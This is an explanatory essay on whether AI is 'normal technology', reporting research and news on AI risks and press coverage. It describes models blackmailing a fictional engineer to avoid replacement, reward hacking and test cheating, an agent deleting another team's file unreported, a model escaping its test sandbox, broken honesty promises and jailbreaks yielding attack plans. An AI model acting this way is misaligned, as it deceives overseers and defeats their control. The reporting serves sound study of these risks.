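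Many readers took the phrase "AI as normal technology" to mean "nothing to see here". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admit that "AI as Technology" might have been a better title, but they wanted a clear alternative to talk of superintelligence. A reviewer for the online law journal Jotwell thought the phrase could become a "bumper-sticker-worthy catchphrase", and some of AI's critics dislike it for that reason. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk on AI in education, Watters (2026) objects to calling AI normal at all.

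### Why they expect slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish three things that news reports often treat as one. A capability is what a model can do, an application is a product that someone builds with it, and adoption is people and organisations using that product. For example, even if a model can summarise a medical consultation, a hospital still needs a program that files the summary under the right patient, and doctors who have learned when to check it.

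The 2025 essay predicts that the whole process will take decades, partly because mistakes can harm people. DeepMind's AlphaZero took only a few hours to learn to play chess better than any human, because losing a practice game harms nobody. Self-driving cars improve in a similar loop, where better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. That loop took more than twenty years because each step had to be safe enough for a public road.

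Organisations also have to change. Factory owners who installed electric motors gained little until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired and trained workers. Electricity's effect did not show clearly in productivity figures until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

High exam scores don't remove these obstacles. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 percent on the American bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge of the law, which language models are good at retrieving. Much of a lawyer's work calls for judgements with no single right answer.

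People do not always use the tools they have access to. Almost a year after OpenAI first offered ChatGPT users models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent used them on any given day, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. They also cite a survey in which the share of American doctors asking a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11 percent in 2023 to about 12 percent in 2024.

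### Control without alignment

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they deny that this must lead to a loss of control. They argue that a capable system is dangerous only if it also gains power, meaning the ability to change the world. Bostrom and Yudkowsky doubt that anyone could keep a very capable system from gaining power, so they think safety depends on its goals. *AI as Normal Technology* argues that people can keep such a system from gaining power. For example, a company can give an AI agent access only to the files it needs, make its actions reversible, and install a circuit breaker that halts it when it crosses a set limit.

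"AI as Normal Technology" argues that training a model to refuse harmful requests is much less reliable than defenses such as email filters and browser warnings, because the model often can't tell what a request is for. A criminal who wants an employee's password can ask for a friendly, persuasive email, and an honest marketing department might ask for the same one. Filters and warnings can stop the fraud whoever wrote the message.

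Narayanan and Kapoor answer the paperclip story by arguing that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible stole them or ignored traffic laws, its owners would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Bostrom anticipated this reply with the "treacherous turn", the idea that a machine might behave well until it became powerful. Narayanan and Kapoor respond that deception is an important engineering problem, that developers already test for it, and that better AI will help detect it.

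"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment "speculative", meaning that we don't yet know whether the risk exists. In early 2025, astronomers put the chance that the asteroid YR4 would hit the Earth in 2032 at about 2 percent. It was either on course to hit or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the question. Misalignment may likewise turn out to carry no risk of catastrophe, and research could help to show this. Until then, the paper argues, any percentage is a guess, because forecasters have neither a record of similar events, as car insurers do, nor an exact model, as poker players do.

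That is a good objection to multiplying a 1 percent chance of extinction by 8.3 billion lives. It is a weaker objection to Price's rule about grave dangers, because astronomers kept measuring YR4 while they were unsure.

The essay also relies on companies having reasons to be careful. Among makers of self-driving cars, the cautious Waymo did well, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and shut down. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media went differently. When a car hits someone, people usually know which car it was, but researchers still argue about how recommendation software has affected its users. Harm from biased software can also be hard to trace, as it was with the hospital program. The essay leaves out military AI, so its argument doesn't cover one of the areas where a failure could kill the most people.

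### Resilience

A government that fears superintelligence will want as few organisations as possible to have the most powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor think restricting access in this way would make other dangers worse. Their list begins with entrenched bias and discrimination, and includes job losses, inequality, mass surveillance and concentrated power. They prefer resilience, which means preparing society to limit damage wherever it comes from.

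In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) agreed with Narayanan and Kapoor that AI was changing the economy slowly, but thought its dangers abnormal enough to justify extraordinary rules, such as stopping companies from selling some models. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026). They argued that countries could limit the spread of nuclear weapons because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. A ban would therefore delay the spread of such models by a few months at most, unless governments also controlled what researchers may publish.

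Rather than restrict AI, people who see it as an ordinary technology would pay for AI-assisted security tests at schools, hospitals and power grids, reward people who report software flaws, and screen orders for synthetic DNA. They point out that the American government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it. It later dropped most of the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible.

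In their reply, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Slow adoption gives workers and employers time to adjust, but an attacker could strike before a hospital has fixed its computers. Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that American governments have done little so far to build resilience, so legislators have to choose between this early work and restrictions that may not last.

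### Serious risks without extinction

Other writers expect AI to do grave harm but want people to stop talking about extinction. Coxon's resignation post, which warned that AI could kill everyone, went viral in September 2026, and several of these writers spoke up in the weeks that followed.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took this position in 2023. CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023) reported that he signed the pause letter but not the extinction statement. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts that people at the leading companies sincerely fear extinction, and that superintelligence will presumably arrive one day. But he says he has never seen anyone explain convincingly how a superintelligence would get from a motive to killing every human. He thinks the people who warn of extinction underestimate humanity and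 know nothing about war. He also blames them for making AI companies richer and more powerful, because investors "toss in billions more" after each warning. The claim about investors is hard to establish, since they could also see that customers were paying for the products.

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) discusses how journalists handle the warnings. He complains that nobody asked the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger how he had arrived at a chance of extinction above 10 percent within a decade. Ball thinks such claims can obscure real dangers, whether or not anyone intends them to. In a separate article for Prospect, he says the industry itself imposed the extinction story.

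Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, takes a milder view. He told Axios that "obviously we should worry about the apocalypse," but he worries that people who are afraid of dying won't discuss how to use AI to help workers instead of replacing them (Mills, 2026, *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*).

The dangers these writers name are quite different from one another, and from the ones in the essay that Noema published in 2023:

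| | Immediate threats |
|---|---|
| Noema, 2023 | Surveillance, disinformation, military misuse, harm to workers, cyberattacks, loss of privacy, biased decisions |
| Marcus, September 2026 | Concentration of power in the leading AI companies |
| Ball, September 2026 | Fraud, sexual images of children, copyright violations, political deepfakes |
| Mollick, November 2026 | Lost jobs, damage to schools |

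In 2023 Marcus worried most about fake pictures and elections, according to Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Moriarty (2026) reported in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that by October 2026 he expected AI to cost lives and thought that letting companies police themselves left infrastructure vulnerable. He doesn't share Mollick's worry about work, and Futurism describes an article in which he argued that AI won't take people's jobs any time soon.

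When ProPublica investigated COMPAS in 2016, a "present harm" usually meant an unfair score that an official gave someone. Ball and Mollick don't list bias, partly because people now use AI directly. Some have grown dependent on chatbot companions, and some have developed delusions that a flattering chatbot encouraged, which journalists call "AI psychosis". Narayanan and Kapoor say these problems surprised most observers, while the election manipulation many had predicted had not appeared by September 2025.

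Misuse has also become more alarming. US government investigators reported in November 2026 that they had posed as attackers and persuaded four leading chatbots to draw up usable plans to set off a bomb and sabotage the electricity grid. Each took under 12 hours, according to Kornbluh (2026) in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that refusals are a weak defence, but it also makes the delay in building other defences more worrying.

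Writers who explain AI through its present harms may now have to include a model that got past its developer's controls. OpenAI was testing the model in an environment that should have been sealed, but the model got out and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing data. Reporters wrote that it had "gone rogue". Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards against hacking and had accidentally left a route to the internet. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI left the route open and the model used it against instructions.

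### The argument in late 2026

AI has improved faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expected. In the 2025 essay they judged that its effect on real software engineering was hard to measure but seemed modest. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. They replied in a June 2026 essay, listed in *At a glance*, that AI hasn't replaced software engineers and won't.

In the same essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is hard to test. One experiment tested whether language models could persuade people to give up a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor object that people often give to charity willingly.

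The pace of AI research matters more, because Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that they were more likely to be wrong if AI began to improve itself. They thought the field was "nowhere close" to that. In August 2026, they reported from two case studies that AI agents couldn't yet do open-ended AI research. Three months later, Kornbluh cited the evaluator METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, mostly because AI was doing more of the work. People still direct that work, but the field is no longer "nowhere close" to AI improving itself.

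Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast about the economy has done much better. In May 2026, they could cite Thompson's own evidence that American growth was average, unemployment was below 5 percent, and employment and pay were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. Mollick said in November that the chief executives he talks to "don't know what to do with this technology". That month the blog How to Think About Technology described people as adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

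Narayanan and Kapoor say that news of a breakthrough shouldn't count against them, because they predicted slow effects, not slow invention. Narayanan was still defending the thesis in October 2026, on The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power*. The distinction is fair, and it explains why AI could solve famous problems in mathematics in 2026 while most offices changed much less. A wrong proof hurts nobody, and computers can check proofs. But effects that start slowly could still speed up later. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI like earlier inventions.

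The break-in at Hugging Face challenges a different part of the thesis, Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that risks appear when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. That claim is why they worry less about how fast capabilities grow. OpenAI's model escaped during a test. Mitchell's account suggests that ordinary security would have stopped it, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but the model could do harm without any customer adopting it first.

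## Do today's failures tell us about more capable systems?

People can read most AI failures in the news, like the break-in at Hugging Face, either as ordinary engineering mistakes or as early signs of lost control. Christian would expect such failures to get worse as systems become more capable, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect engineers to fix them one at a time. To judge between these views, readers need to know what happened, but headlines often left out important conditions, as three stories from 2025 show.

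### The chatbot that flattered everyone

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained that the model praised whatever they said, and on 28 April the company began to withdraw the update. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model tells people what they want to hear.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained why an update had made its model flatter users more. It trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on several measures. The update added a measure based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and OpenAI thinks this change and others together weakened the main measure, which had kept flattery in check.

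A few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and no test measured sycophancy, so OpenAI went ahead with the release. Like the people who checked the hospital software against costs, the company had judged its model partly by the proxy it trained on.

OpenAI admitted that the model fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, as well as flattering users. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, ChatGPT answered, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger", according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an item in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter. According to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

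Technology writers mostly treated the episode as a product fault. The programmer and blogger Willison (2025) called it "an AI personality bug" and compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage. Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025) also treated the explanation as a postmortem. These descriptions aren't wrong, but "bug" suggests a fault in one product, whereas OpenAI had described a risk of training any model on people's approval.

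### Grok's antisemitic posts

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Adolf Hitler, made antisemitic remarks about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR used that name in its headline, and the *Guardian*'s headline was "Musk's AI firm forced to delete posts praising Hitler from Grok chatbot".

xAI apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the instructions Grok received, which had been in force for 16 hours. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to match the tone of the post it was answering. When users posted hateful things, Grok replied in kind. Musk's own explanation was that Grok had been "too eager to please".

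Reporters covered Grok's praise of Hitler as a story about hate speech and about Musk, who had complained about the chatbot's politics and had just announced an improved version. That was reasonable, because people at xAI wrote Grok's instructions. But the first reports appeared before xAI's apology, so they could not explain how much Grok's fault resembled ChatGPT's. Both systems echoed their users, ChatGPT because of its training and Grok, by xAI's account, because of its instructions. Grok's training probably mattered too, since other chatbots would refuse to praise Hitler in any tone.

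### Claude and the engineer's affair

In May 2025 Anthropic published its safety tests of a new model, Claude Opus 4. In one test, the model worked as an assistant at a fictional company. It read emails suggesting that the company would soon replace it with another AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. It did this in 84 percent of runs even when the emails described the new system as more capable and as sharing its values.

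TechCrunch's headline was "Anthropic's new AI model turns to blackmail when engineers try to take it offline", and the BBC's was "AI system resorts to blackmail if told it will be removed". The engineer and the planned removal were fictional, and Anthropic had designed the test so that the model could only blackmail the engineer or accept being replaced. When it had more options, it tended to email pleas to decision-makers instead. Both articles explained the restricted choice further down, so people missed it only if they read no further than the headline or heard the story from someone else.

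Journalists therefore presented the flattery as a product fault, the hateful posts as prejudice, and the blackmail as a sign of lost control. Only the blackmail resembles the resistance to correction that Bostrom feared, and it is also the only one of the three that did not affect real people.

### From small faults to larger ones

A single incident can't show whether small faults lead to larger ones. Experiments are more useful, because researchers can create a small fault on purpose and then look for others.

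In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw, without mentioning the flaw. They then asked the model about other things. On eight selected questions, it gave malicious or harmful answers about 20 percent of the time. For example, it wrote that AI should enslave humans and suggested that a bored user take a large dose of sleeping pills. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. On a wider set of questions fixed in advance, the retrained model gave malicious or harmful answers about 6 percent of the time.

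Their comparisons help explain why. Copies of the model behaved normally when trained on sound code, and also when trained on the same flawed code if the user in the examples had requested it for a computer security class. The flaws alone therefore did not cause the change. The model seems to have learned something broader from examples in which an assistant harms a user who trusts it.

This is good evidence that a narrow fault can spread to unrelated behaviour, but weaker evidence about loss of control. The researchers deliberately trained the model on bad examples, most of its answers stayed normal, and the bad ones were remarks, not plans it carried out. OpenAI's researchers later found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect, though someone has to notice it first.

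Some faults are harder to notice. In training, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intended. As long as the grader rewards the right things, such a model behaves the same as one that learned what its developers intended. In an example from *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a user asked a partly trained OpenAI model for a random odd number. A stray block of data indicated that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

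The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, measures this tendency. The researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and OpenAI's leaders, or users, prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another on a set with the preferences swapped. For any behaviour *f*, they then calculated:

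gap = (rate of *f* when the grader wants *f* and the other party does not) − (rate of *f* when the other party wants *f* and the grader does not)

A large positive gap means the model follows the grader. The swap is needed because a model that learns only what the grader likes may assume that users like the same thing and adopt it for their sake.

Most of the experiments used harmless choices, such as single or double quotation marks in code, but one concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use an editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often two versions of OpenAI's o3, one from earlier and one from later in the same training run, broke the promise.

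| | Grader wants the task finished, leaders want honesty | Grader wants honesty, leaders want the task finished | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late version | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended far more on what it had learned about the grader. The 9 percent is more striking than the 87 percent, because this version already broke the promise about 87 percent of the time before it saw any of the documents. A tester who saw only the 9 percent copy would think it honest, though it might behave worse if the grading changed.

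Højmark and colleagues also applied the measure to models that Redwood Research, a safety research group, had trained to cheat on tests. On a choice of coding style that had nothing to do with cheating, this training raised the average gap from 33 to 86 points in one open model, but only from 2 to 15 in another. To check the method, they trained three more models to please a known party. The measure identified the right party in most cases, but on three of four sets of tasks it wrongly suggested that the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader.

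The o3 versions had no safety training, and the public never used them. The trend was clear on some coding tasks and uncertain on others. The researchers expect the tendency to grow as companies do more reinforcement learning, but so far the evidence for an upward trend comes from one training run.

Cheating can also carry over from one task to the next. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70 percent cheated on a new problem, compared with 32 percent of agents that had seen no earlier work. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's attempt to cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated.

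### Who cheats least

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* shows that the newest models can cheat without being trained to. The security company launched it in December 2026 with results for 20 models on ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that each model goes through 25 scenarios five times, and that cheating includes tampering with the scoring or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, a user asked an agent to free up space in shared storage. The agent deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report the deletion.

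| Model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google's Gemini 4 models | 8.0% to 19.5% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| xAI's Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The strongest models are at the top of this table, whereas they would be at the bottom if cheating simply increased with capability. This favours Narayanan and Kapoor's view, but the samples are small. Astra's 0.8 percent is about one run in 125, and the margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 percent. The o3 experiments also make a low score hard to interpret, because a model that has learned to please graders should do well on any test it recognises as one.

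Gray Swan files cheating under "loss of control", one of its catastrophic risks, and bias under "general risks". Cawley (2026) also links cheating to more serious risks in its headline, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. The rate of cheating on ordinary tasks can't establish that link by itself. The best support for it is the break-in at the company Hugging Face, which began when OpenAI agents tried to get a better score on a security test by cheating. According to Faisal, roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to fool the test's scorer.

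### Staged tests and human words

Critics complain that researchers set up situations that invite bad behaviour and then describe the results in human terms. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, makes this case by comparing research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. When the chimpanzee Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and "bird", some researchers thought she had invented a name for it, but she may just have been signing about the water and the bird separately. The paper finds the same weaknesses in AI research: too many anecdotes, too few comparison conditions and too much readiness to see human traits. The team includes staff of the UK's AI Security Institute, which runs such tests itself.

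The blackmail test is open to this criticism. Language models learn from a lot of fiction, and an inbox that contains both a secret affair and an impending shutdown looks like the start of a thriller. Anthropic conceded this in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up that tested 16 models from several companies in similar scenarios. The paper compared the effect to Chekhov's gun, the rule that a gun on stage in the first act has to go off later.

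But the best reply comes from the same study, in which Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in 55.1 percent of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5 percent of those where it wrote that it was being tested. If it had only been playing a part in an obvious story, it should have resorted to blackmail more often when it wrote that it was being tested. What a model writes about its situation isn't conclusive, but the result suggests that staging can hide bad behaviour as well as provoke it. Højmark and colleagues saw something similar when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader and the user as a test and sided with the user. They put their false information into training documents partly to avoid this problem.

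Researchers can also defend a staged test as a kind of crash test. Engineers drive cars into walls to find out what breaks, and the results are useful even though most drivers avoid walls. The comparison supports publishing the blackmail result, but not treating the 84 percent as a forecast. Road safety officials know how often drivers crash, but no one has a comparable figure for how often an AI office assistant will have a secret to exploit and no other options.

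Models also misbehave without being prompted to. In July 2026, the UK institute (AISI) studied cheating in security tests that had explicit rules, and did not prompt any model to cheat. It counted breaking a rule or going outside the task's limits as an attempt to cheat. The five models made such attempts in 7.8 to 14.1 percent of runs, according to *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site. In one case, a configuration error had made the task impossible, but the model kept trying. It wrote code that contacted internet services outside the institute and set off a security alert, though it did no damage.

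Reports from ordinary users point the same way, but are less dramatic than their presentation suggests. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified complaints about AI agents. A language model rated 79 percent of them negligible or minor and 3.4 percent severe. A smaller collection from the evaluation group METR, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, has 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. None of the agents took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase the evidence, so routine checks could have caught them all. METR considers these agents far from capable of an escape that could survive a determined effort to shut it down.

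The complaint about language is harder to answer. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, Constantin (2026) wrote that most of the models "would not admit it when asked", which makes a false answer sound like a sign of guilt. The institute itself had warned that cheating need not involve a human-like intention to deceive. In August 2026, its testers found agents taking unauthorised actions, including trying to trick a person into running malicious code. The headlines *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* (Stanciuc, 2026) and *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* (Stokel-Walker) both included the test setting, but *Scientific American* ran the second article under the words "AI agents went 'rogue' again".

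Such reports can use human verbs and still be accurate. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns that certain actions were against the rules and then took them, so "cheated" is a fair summary. The institute's main warning is that if models keep cheating at the same rate as they become more capable, the cheating will be harder to detect and will do more damage when it succeeds. That warning doesn't depend on any claim about the models' intentions. When writers use a word like "rogue" instead of describing the conditions, readers have to guess whether the system escaped, broke a rule or did what a tester had set it up to do.

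### Where the two fields meet

If failures of present systems are informative about later ones, people who study present systems and people who study later ones should be working on many of the same problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such problems by sorting 3,550 papers by the risks they address and the remedies they propose. Of these papers, 1,770 came from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 were on AI safety.

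They found that AI ethics and AI safety research overlap a good deal. Researchers in both fields worry that nobody can explain how a system reached its output, that benchmarks measure the wrong thing, that systems fail when conditions change, and that governance is inadequate. Both groups also try to learn what people value and build it into systems. Their reasons often differ, however. Ethics researchers want explanations so that someone can be held to account after a failure, while safety researchers want them to prevent the failure.

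Some subjects appear almost entirely in safety papers or almost entirely in ethics papers. Safety papers rarely deal with the use of algorithms to manage workers or with people's ability to contest automated decisions, and they almost never include affected people in the research. Ethics papers rarely deal with self-improving systems, collusion between AI agents or models whose written reasoning misrepresents how they reached an answer. The paper's scheme classifies sycophancy as a safety risk and emotional over-reliance on AI as an ethics risk, but OpenAI was worried about both in the case of GPT-4o's update.

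Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four ways for the fields to deal with their differences. In radical confrontation, each tries to discredit the other. In disengagement, researchers avoid the argument and continue their technical work. In compartmentalised coexistence, they share conferences, but one group studies fairness, the other studies alignment, and neither examines how the two interact. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh prefer critical bridging, in which researchers state their disagreements openly and collaborate on shared problems. They concede that confrontation may be better when a compromise would weaken the rules on AI.

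The language of the two sets of papers has grown more similar, mostly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers, though the authors caution that AI writing tools may be making all scientific prose more alike. One author classified the papers from titles and abstracts alone, and the safety collection omits the blogs where much of that field's argument takes place. Even a perfect map of the literature would show only that the fields share topics. To learn whether a biased hiring program and an agent that evades its monitors fail for the same reason, researchers would have to study the systems themselves. The authors leave open whether one framework could treat bias and loss of control as different degrees of lost human agency.

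### What would settle it

The most convincing evidence would be a prediction that came true. Researchers could use the cheating rates of today's 20 models to rank how often each will overstep in real work, and check the ranking against companies' logs a year later. They could then test whether the faults of a developer's weaker models predict those of its next, stronger ones. If the ranking held, small failures would deserve the attention that headlines give them, but otherwise an incident such as a deleted file would be little more than a reason to fix one product.

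Another test is to train a model to stop flattering its users and see whether it also becomes less likely to deceive testers in situations the training never covered. If it does, that would suggest a common cause. If the flattery stops but the deception continues, what Christian treats as one problem may be two. Researchers would also need to repeat the grader experiment at several companies, on finished models that have had safety training. This would require the companies' cooperation, because outsiders can't retrain a closed model or inspect earlier versions of it.

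None of this would fully answer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because a pattern that held through five generations of models could still fail in the sixth if that generation were the first able to defeat its monitors.

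## What the press covers

Most people learn about AI's dangers from the news, and critics often say that extinction dominates the coverage. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies how the media cover technology, argues in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* that doomsday scenarios flooded the media in mid-2023. Her examples include a TIME cover from that June with the words "THE END OF HUMANITY". Bode (2026) similarly complains in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* that the press spent weeks in September 2026 telling the public that software was about to kill everyone.

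The counts published so far contradict what critics say about how often extinction appears in the news, at least for the years up to 2024. They are much less informative about what readers notice and remember.

### Extinction in 42,853 articles

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is the most direct test. The researchers searched for English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 that mentioned any of 41 AI terms, such as "chatbot" or "facial recognition". They kept national news outlets that a fact-checking site had rated for political leaning, and managed to download 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o then summarised the harms that each article attributed to AI, finding at least one in 16,312 articles. It sorted all 47,731 harms into categories that two of the researchers had developed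 by labelling 1,060 of them by hand.

| Type of harm | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal risks | 50.6% |
| Economic harm, such as lost jobs (part of societal) | 25.3% |
| Deception and manipulation (part of societal) | 18.5% |
| Legal and rights-related risks | 32.9% |
| Privacy (part of legal) | 13.6% |
| Discrimination and bias (part of legal) | 13.0% |
| Cognitive risks, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
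| Unsafe content, such as sexual deepfakes | 8.29% |
| Existential risks | 7.24% |
| Environmental risks | 1.86% |

Bias appeared almost twice as often as existential risk, and economic harm more than three times as often. Most of the 42,853 downloaded articles reported no harm, so existential risk appeared in only about 2.8 percent of the total and bias in about 5 percent. The existential category also includes some stories about misaligned systems and loss of control that don't involve extinction.

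Right-biased outlets mentioned existential risks somewhat more often than left-biased ones, in 9.1 percent of their articles on harms compared with 6.8 percent. By region, the share was highest in Europe and the Middle East, at 9 percent. It was 23.1 percent in right-biased outlets in Australia and New Zealand, but the sample contains very few articles from them.

The sample has large gaps. All the articles are in English, none come from Latin America, and 43 percent come from the United States. The researchers could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, because the rest were behind paywalls or had disappeared. If subscription newspapers write about extinction more often than free sites do, the true share is higher.

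GPT-4o also made many mistakes. Researchers grade this kind of sorting by precision, the proportion of the model's labels that are correct, and recall, the proportion of true cases that it finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.60, where 1 would be perfect. This score is an average over all categories, with rare ones counting as much as common ones. Some of the worst scores were in categories that the researchers then dropped, such as concentration of power, at 0.33. On existential risk, GPT-4o scored 0.84, even though the printed instructions define existential threats as unequal access to AI, apparently by mistake. It found 36 of the 38 existential harms in the hand-labelled sample but wrongly added about 12 others, so it may have overstated how often the subject came up. The figure for bias is less certain because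 the paper gives a score only for the whole legal category, 0.72.

A 34-month average can also hide a short burst of coverage. Suppose existential risk appeared in 40 percent of articles on AI's harms during two months of 2023 and in 5 percent during the other 32 months. With the same number of articles each month, the average would be about 7 percent, close to the real figure. Weiss-Blatt's complaint about mid-2023 could therefore be right even though extinction was a minor subject over the whole period.

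### Articles and attention

Allaham and his co-authors recorded only whether an article mentioned a harm, whereas McCombs and Shaw measured space and airtime. A front-page investigation therefore counts the same as a short item on page 20, and an article about chatbots in schools with one sentence on extinction counts as much as a TIME cover story.

Extinction stories may also attract more readers. Weiss-Blatt's Freethink article quotes a Guardian writer who said a piece on worst-case AI scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on best-case scenarios. A *Financial Times* essay warning of "God-like AI" was the most-read story on the newspaper's website that day, according to its author. If a newspaper ran 7 articles on extinction and 13 on bias, and each extinction article drew five times as many readers, people would open extinction articles 35 times for every 13 times they opened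 articles on bias. The real ratio could be quite different, because the Guardian writer compared a worst-case piece with a best-case one, not with one about bias.

A count of articles also does not measure what people share with friends or remember a month later. A reader might forget ten reports on data leaks but remember one headline that said her children could die.

A count of news items can understate television's reach, because a broadcast seen by a national audience would be one item among tens of thousands. Bonilla (2026), in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance*, reported for the conservative media monitor NewsBusters that AI was the "consensus top story" on American evening news in mid-September 2026. Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of echoing hysterical fears of an "AI Apocalypse". The accusation is partisan, but anyone can check which story opened a broadcast.

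### Bias against whom?

Counts of articles about bias have a different problem because outlets disagree about who suffers from it. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found this in 31,252 articles published from January 2022 to October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Of these, 12,385 reported harms, which GPT-4o sorted into the seven categories of MIT's AI Risk Repository, a merger of 56 earlier lists of AI risks. Its macro F1 was much higher this time, at 0.90 on 300 hand-labelled harms. But the study isn't an independent check on the 27-country count, because it uses the same news database and months.

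The most common subjects were malicious use of AI, in 31 to 39 percent of each country's articles on harms, and socioeconomic and environmental harm, in 25 to 45 percent. Discrimination and toxic content ranged from 15.5 percent in India to 25.9 percent in Israel. A category called "AI system safety, failures and limitations" reached 20 percent in the United States. That category includes everyday faults, such as a chatbot whose safeguards break easily, as well as loss of control, so the figure does not measure coverage of extinction and is not directly comparable with the 7.24 percent from the 27-country count.

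Right-biased American outlets reported discrimination and toxic content in 36.1 percent of their articles on AI harms, compared with 24.9 percent for left-biased outlets. The subjects of the articles help explain this surprising result.

| | Examples from left-biased outlets | Examples from right-biased outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | Mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour; a pregnant woman arrested after a false face match | Google's Gemini picturing America's founding fathers as people of colour; chatbots skewed against conservatives |
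| Malicious use | AI that spreads far-right conspiracy theories | Governments that use AI to suppress conservative views |
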